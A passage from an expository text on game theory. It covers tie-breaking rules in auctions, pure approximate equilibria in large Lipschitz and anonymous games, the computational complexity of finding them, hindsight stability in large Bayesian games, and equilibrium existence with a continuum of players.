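where β(r) is the bid of a firm of strength r. For r = t to be optimal, rβ(r) must increase at the rate 2, which means that every firm bids 2. But then they always tie.

Always bidding 2 becomes an equilibrium if the firms also report their strengths and the firm with the higher report wins ties. A firm of strength t wants to win at a price of 2 exactly when its rival is weaker, so it reports truthfully and has an expected profit of t²/2. If it bid slightly more, it would always win, but its expected profit would be about t − 1/2, which is never more than t²/2.

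Reny reports that Matthew Jackson, Leo Simon, Jeroen Swinkels and William Zame proved in 2002 that a suitable rule always exists in a general class of Bayesian games. Their theorem extends Simon and Zame's result on sharing rules. Applying that result directly to distributional strategies would not work, because it would assign payoffs to whole strategies, and these might not be the expected payoffs of any rule for dividing the prize at particular bids and signals.

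The rule must also give players a reason to report truthfully. In the private-value example where everyone bids 1, giving ties to a bidder with a value above 2 would remove the drop in payoffs. But a bidder with a lower value could then raise their chance of winning from 1/4 to 3/4 by claiming a value above 2. Jackson and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists under some rule that avoids such problems. They assume that the sets of signals are compact metric spaces and that payoffs are continuous in the signals. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean report that Balder later extended the analysis to signals in any measurable space.

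With private values, the tie rule often does not matter. Jackson and Swinkels used this in 2005 to prove existence under ordinary tie rules, without assuming that signals are affiliated. To illustrate, suppose the two-bidder auction with values on [1, 3] has an equilibrium under some tie rule based on reports. If the bidders tied with positive probability at a bid below both values, at least one of them would lose some of those ties and would do better by bidding slightly more. Neither bidder can regularly bid above their value, because someone would then sometimes win at a loss. Ties therefore have probability zero, and changing the rule leaves equilibrium payoffs the same. The change also creates no profitable deviations, because a bidder could have earned almost as much under the old rule by bidding slightly more.

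This reasoning fails for the licence because a firm wants to win ties only against weaker rivals. The reports provide information about a rival that the rival's bid alone cannot.

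## Many players with small influence

An even number n of people each choose between two beaches, A and B. Half are conformists, who like company, and half are loners. If a fraction p of the other people choose A, a conformist gets p − 1/2 at A and 1/2 − p at B, and a loner gets the reverse. With two people, the game is matching pennies.

The game has no pure equilibrium for any even n. If one beach is more crowded, at least one loner is on it and would gain by moving. If the numbers are equal, each person would have one more companion on the other beach, so the conformists want to move. But a conformist who moves from an equal split gains only 1/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with 100 people. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (Carmona, 2004) uses this game to show that arbitrarily large games can lack an exact pure equilibrium. Approximate pure equilibria exist much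 more widely when each player has little influence on the others.

### Sampling from a mixed equilibrium

The Lipschitz constant δ of a finite game is the most that any player's payoff can change when a single opponent switches strategy. It does not limit how much a player's payoff can change when that player switches strategy. In the beach game, δ = 1/(n − 1).

Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, first note an easy case. If δ ≤ ε/2n, all players can switch at once from any pure profile to best replies to that profile, and each reply will still be within ε of the best after the switch. This is because the other n − 1 players' switches change a player's payoff from any strategy by less than ε/2. The paper's main theorem allows a much larger δ.

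**Theorem (Azrieli and Shmaya).** A game with n players and at most m strategies each has a pure ε-equilibrium if δ ≤ ε/√(8n log(2mn)).

The proof uses a concentration inequality. Suppose n independent random choices determine a number F, and changing any one of them changes F by at most δ. Then F differs from its mean by r or more with probability at most 2 exp(−r²/(2nδ²)).

*Proof.* By Nash's theorem the game has a mixed equilibrium μ. Draw a pure strategy for every player from μ. For any player i and strategy h, the payoff from h against the opponents' drawn strategies depends on n − 1 independent choices. By the inequality with r = ε/2, it differs from its mean by more than ε/2 with probability below 1/(mn). There are at most mn combinations of a player and a strategy, so with positive probability none of these payoffs differs from its mean by more than ε/2. Let a be a profile drawn from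 μ for which this holds. Then for every player i and strategy h,

uᵢ(h, a₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(h, μ₋ᵢ) + ε/2 ≤ uᵢ(aᵢ, μ₋ᵢ) + ε/2 ≤ uᵢ(a) + ε.

The middle inequality holds because player i chooses aᵢ with positive probability in equilibrium, so aᵢ is a best reply to μ₋ᵢ. ∎

For m = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n, the condition becomes n ≥ 800 log(4n), which requires 8,332 players. The easy bound never applies when δ = 1/n. Replacing the concentration inequality with McDiarmid's inequality, which has a better constant, with 2r²/(nδ²) in the exponent, reduces the number of players required to about 1,800.

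The proof also suggests that most draws from μ are approximate equilibria, a property known as self-purification. In the beach game, everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium. With 10,000 people, the chance that anyone could gain more than 0.04 by moving after the tosses is below 1 in 10,000.

The theorem also applies when some opponents affect a player's payoff more than others. Suppose each person's payoff depends only on the average choice of d neighbours in a network, so that δ is about 1/d. Then only d independent choices affect each payoff, and we can replace n by d in the concentration inequality. In a population of a million people with two strategies each, about 12,200 neighbours per person are enough for ε = 0.1.

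### Payoffs that depend only on numbers

A game is anonymous if all players choose from the same m strategies and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own strategy and on how many opponents choose each strategy. Let δ be the most that a player's payoff can change when one opponent switches strategy. Azrieli and Shmaya prove that an anonymous game has a pure ε-equilibrium if δ ≤ ε/(2m), however many players there are. For example, if m = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of players, then 40 players are enough.

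The proof lets each player divide themselves between the strategies. It extends the payoffs from whole numbers of opponents to fractional ones, keeping the same Lipschitz bound. Each extended payoff is continuous, and linear in the player's own division, so the extended game has an equilibrium by the theorem for quasiconcave payoffs.

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B, and the total on A in this equilibrium is 57.3. Players who divide themselves between A and B are indifferent between them, so we can assign enough of these players to A to make the total exactly 57. The number of opponents that any player faces on A changes by less than 2, so payoffs change by less than 2δ. Everyone chose a best reply before the change, so nobody can gain more than 4δ = 2mδ after it. With more strategies, we use the Shapley–Folkman theorem for the rounding, since it implies that all but m − 1 players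 can choose a single strategy without changing the totals.

This proof works even when self-purification fails. In an example by Azrieli and Shmaya, 2N + 1 people choose between going to a restaurant and staying home. The restaurant yields 1 if the number of other diners is within 0.477√N of N, and outside this range the payoff falls by δ per person until it reaches 0. Staying home yields the restaurant's expected payoff when everyone tosses a fair coin, which is close to 1/2 when N is large. Everyone tossing a coin is therefore an equilibrium. But the restaurant then yields 1 about half the time and usually 0 otherwise, so many people would want to switch after seeing the outcome. Pure approximate equilibria exist, for example with everyone at home, but a draw from this mixed equilibrium is rarely one of them.

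### Influence that is too large

Without anonymity, a Lipschitz constant of order 1/√n is too large to guarantee a pure 1/3-equilibrium. For every large enough even n, Azrieli and Shmaya construct a game with n players, two strategies each and Lipschitz constant δ ≤ 60/√n that has no such equilibrium.

Let n = 2k, and arrange k² lights in a square. Each row and each column has its own player, who has a switch that reverses all the lights in that line. Row players want their lights on, and column players want theirs off. To compute a player's payoff, take the number of the player's lights in the desired state, subtract the number in the other state, multiply the difference by 20/√k, and cut off the result at 1 and −1. Each light is a game of matching pennies between a row player and a column player, but each player must choose the same side of the coin in all k games. An opponent's switch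 reverses only one of a player's lights, so it changes the player's payoff by at most 40/√k, which is below 60/√n.

The construction needs an initial pattern of lights for which, whatever the row players do, the numbers of lights on and off differ by more than √k/20 in more than a third of the columns. Choosing a pattern at random shows that one exists. For any fixed setting of the row switches, the difference in a column is the sum of k independent terms, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its standard deviation is √k, so for large k its absolute value is at most √k/20 with probability below 1/25. The probability that at least two thirds of the columns are this balanced is below 1/2ᵏ. There are 2ᵏ settings of the row switches, so with positive probability the pattern works for all of them.

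Suppose this game has a pure 1/3-equilibrium. Using the switch reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so every player must get at least −1/6. In the unbalanced columns payoffs are 1 or −1, so those column players must get 1. Before the cutoff, the column players' payoffs therefore add up to more than k/3 − (2k/3)/6 = 2k/9. The row players' payoffs before the cutoff add up to the negative of this sum, so at least one of them is below −2/9, a contradiction.

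For a fixed number of strategies, the bounds from this example and the existence theorem differ only by a constant factor and a factor of √(log n). The number of strategies also matters. If each player has 2^(n/2) strategies, enough to use a separate coin against each opponent, a similar game with δ = 1/n has no pure 1/8-equilibrium.

### Finding a pure approximate equilibrium

We can turn any finite game into one with a small Lipschitz constant by replacing each player with a population of L players. Each member plays the original game against the average behaviour of the other populations, so when one member switches strategy, the effect on the other populations' payoffs is 1/L of what it would be if the original player switched. If L is large enough, the new game has a pure ε-equilibrium. The fractions of each population choosing each strategy then form a mixed ε-equilibrium of the original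 game. Letting ε go to 0 gives Nash's theorem, so the theorem on pure equilibria is not much easier to prove than Nash's.

Babichenko (2018), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, uses the same construction to find simple mixed equilibria. If two players have a million strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, there is a 0.1-equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a list of about 11,600 strategies, possibly with repeats. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, report a later result for n players with m strategies each, in which each player needs only roughly log n + log m strategies.

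An equilibrium that exists may still be hard to find. The complexity class PPAD is defined using a puzzle called End of Line. An exponentially large network consists of one-way paths and loops, and two short programs compute the next and previous points from any given point. The task is to find another end of a path, given one end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. A problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure converts it into this puzzle, and it is PPAD-complete if another such procedure converts the puzzle into the problem. PPAD-complete problems are unlikely to have polynomial-time algorithms.

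Goldberg and Katzman (2022), in *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, study games in which every pair of players plays a two-player game and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. They prove that for some constant ε > 0, finding a pure ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when δ is of order 1/n^α, for any α strictly between 2/3 and 1. They prove hardness by starting from games in which finding a mixed ε-equilibrium is already known to be PPAD-complete and replacing each player with a population.

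To show that the problem belongs to PPAD, Goldberg and Katzman need to turn a mixed equilibrium into a pure one without random sampling. With two strategies per player, their algorithm fixes the players' choices one at a time. It tracks the sum of the squared differences between the two payoffs of each player who is close to indifferent, and each choice limits how much this sum grows. At the end, the few players who could still gain a lot all switch strategies at once. This works if ε ≥ δ∛(70n²). With δ = 1/n and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs 70,000 players, compared with 8,332 for existence. Goldberg and Katzman leave open whether a deterministic algorithm can close this gap.

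A separate difficulty arises when an algorithm can learn payoffs only by querying one profile at a time. Goldberg and Katzman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, show that even randomised algorithms then need a number of queries exponential in nδ/ε. When δ = 1/n, this ratio is 1/ε, so the bound does not grow with the number of players. Anonymous games are easier, and Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds pure approximate equilibria in them.

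### Hindsight in large Bayesian games

Self-purification extends to games with private signals. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, makes the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible signals and actions, and the players' signals are independent.
- A player's payoff depends on the player's own signal and action, and on the fractions of opponents with each combination of signal and action.
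- The payoff functions are uniformly equicontinuous, meaning that a small change in these fractions has a small effect on every payoff, with the same bound for any number of players.

Then for every ε > 0 there are constants C and B < 1 such that, in every Bayesian Nash equilibrium with n players, the probability is at least 1 − CBⁿ that no player could gain more than ε by changing their action after seeing everyone's signals and actions. The equilibrium itself is exact and may be mixed, but the resulting actions are usually a pure ε-equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows all the signals.

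To see why, suppose a player could gain more than ε in hindsight by switching from a to a′, and that the fractions of opponents are close to their expected values. By equicontinuity, the switch would gain nearly as much whenever the fractions are close to those values, which is almost certain with many players because signals are independent. The player would therefore have expected in advance to gain from a′, which contradicts equilibrium.

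Kalai's 2002 draft of *Large Robust Games* gives an example in which n people choose between two computers, and each is equally likely to prefer either. A person gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the fraction of others who make the same choice. If everyone chooses at the same time, choosing their favourites is an equilibrium. If two people choose in turn, it is not, because the second would rather match the first. With 1,001 people, someone would want to switch in hindsight only if fewer than 4/9 of the others chose the same computer. The probability of this is below 0.1%, so moving late makes little difference.

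*Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) shows more generally that the equilibria of such games remain approximate Nash equilibria even if players move in sequence, learn about earlier choices, make commitments or revise their actions. However, players may not respond optimally to very unlikely histories.

Both equicontinuity and independence matter. Suppose one expert is equally likely to prefer either computer, and everyone else wants only to match the expert. If the others choose by tossing coins, about half of them regret their choice, however many there are. The expert can change anyone's payoff by 1 by switching computers, so the payoffs are not equicontinuous.

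Gradwohl and Kalai give an example with dependent signals. A television programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a 2/3 chance of learning which. Those who learn this stay home if it is good and go out if it is bad. The uninformed get 1/2 at home and 1 − p outside, where p is the fraction of other people who are out. When many people play, most are out if the programme is bad and most are home if it is good. The uninformed want to do the opposite of the majority, so whatever they decide in advance, some of them regret it at least half the time. Joyee Deb and Kalai later removed the assumption that payoffs depend only on fractions of opponents, but kept independence.

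### A continuum of players

In a game with infinitely many players, individual influence can disappear. With countably many players, for example, it can shrink toward zero from each player to the next. *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2026) proves that mixed ε-equilibria exist when all payoffs satisfy a common Lipschitz bound L that gives later players less influence. Later players' own payoffs then hardly depend on what they choose, so all but the first N players can use a default strategy if L/2^(N+1) < ε/2. If L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this leaves only four players to consider.

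The more common approach is to treat the players as points of [0, 1] and measure the size of a group by its length. No single player then affects the fraction of players who choose each strategy. If half of the people in the beach game choose each beach, everyone is indifferent between them, so this is an exact pure equilibrium.

David Schmeidler proved in 1973 that such equilibria exist when there are finitely many actions and each player's payoff depends continuously on the average of the others' choices. Andreu Mas-Colell generalised this in 1984 to compact metric action sets and payoffs u(a, ν) that depend continuously on the player's own action a and the distribution ν of everyone's actions. Neither theorem involves private signals or requires quasiconcave payoffs.

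Mas-Colell describes a game by the distribution of payoff functions in the population. An **equilibrium distribution** is a joint distribution τ of payoff functions and actions whose marginal on payoff functions is the given one, and which puts probability one on pairs (u, a) such that a maximises u against the distribution of actions in τ. The existence proof works like the one for distributional strategies, with payoff functions in place of signals.

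An equilibrium distribution determines how many players with a given payoff function choose each action, but not which players do. When there are finitely many actions, we can divide the players into groups of the right sizes and obtain an exact pure equilibrium.

Carmona proves that, for finitely many pure strategies, Mas-Colell's theorem is equivalent to the following statement about finite games: if payoffs come from an equicontinuous family, every large enough game has an ε-equilibrium in which all but a fraction ε of the players use pure strategies. Equicontinuity cannot be dropped, because if we multiply the payoffs in the beach game by n − 1, some player can gain at least 1 by deviating from any pure profile, however large n is.

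Related work on mean field games uses equilibria with a continuum of players as approximate equilibria for large finite populations. The usual results bound only a player's average gain from deviating. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) bounds the gain in every state, under a strong Lipschitz condition. Under a weaker one, the bound holds for a group of players whose size grows as a power of the population size.

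### Discontinuous payoffs with a continuum of players

Carmona and Podczeck (2013), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with a Measure Space of Players*, extend continuous security, in which a player's securing reply can follow the others' choices, to a continuum of players. Let y be the list of statistics through which the players' choices affect payoffs, such as the fraction who choose each action. In the simplest version, every y that does not come from an equilibrium must have a neighbourhood U and a target α(t) for each player t such that

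- almost every player t has replies that yield at least α(t) at every y′ in U, and
- at every strategy profile whose statistics lie in U, a group of players with positive measure get less than their targets.

Each player's replies must form a correspondence with a closed graph, and the replies and targets must vary measurably across players. Under the assumptions below, the game then has an exact pure equilibrium. This result does not require convex action sets or quasiconcave payoffs for individually negligible players.

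In one of Carmona and Podczeck's examples, each player chooses A, B or C, and everyone's payoff depends on the fraction p of players who choose A. The table uses a jump of 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 1/2 | p | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| p > 1/2 | p | 0.9 − p | 0.5 |

If p = 1/2, the profile is an equilibrium exactly when nobody chooses B. The payoff from B is not upper semicontinuous, because it drops from almost 0.5 to 0.4 when p reaches 1/2. The value function is not lower semicontinuous either, because it is 0.6 at p = 1/2 but close to 0.5 nearby. So an earlier theorem by Balder, which requires both properties, does not apply.

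The game is continuously secure. Consider a profile with p = 1/2 where some players choose B, and let every target be 0.5. Choosing C always yields at least 0.5. At all nearby values of y, some players choose A and some choose B. If p is below 1/2, those who choose A get less than 0.5; otherwise, those who choose B get less than 0.5. When p differs from 1/2, payoffs are continuous nearby, so there is nothing more to check.

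If payoffs depend on the negligible players only through finitely many averages, the theorem needs only an ordinary continuum of these players, such as [0, 1]. If payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions in an infinite set, the negligible players must form a **super-atomless** space, in which no countable collection of subgroups of any group with positive measure can approximate all its other subgroups. Length on [0, 1] does not have this property, but it can be extended to a measure that does. The theorem also allows individually important players alongside the continuum if their action sets are convex. Khan and colleagues' theorem on finitely additive strategies allows any set of players and any bounded payoffs, but its equilibria may be mixed.

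Carmona and Podczeck apply their theorem to income taxation. The government chooses a tax schedule, and a continuum of workers with different skills choose how much to work. The tax may jump at some income, so earning slightly more can abruptly change a worker's take-home pay. Carmona and Podczeck prove that an optimal schedule exists despite these jumps.
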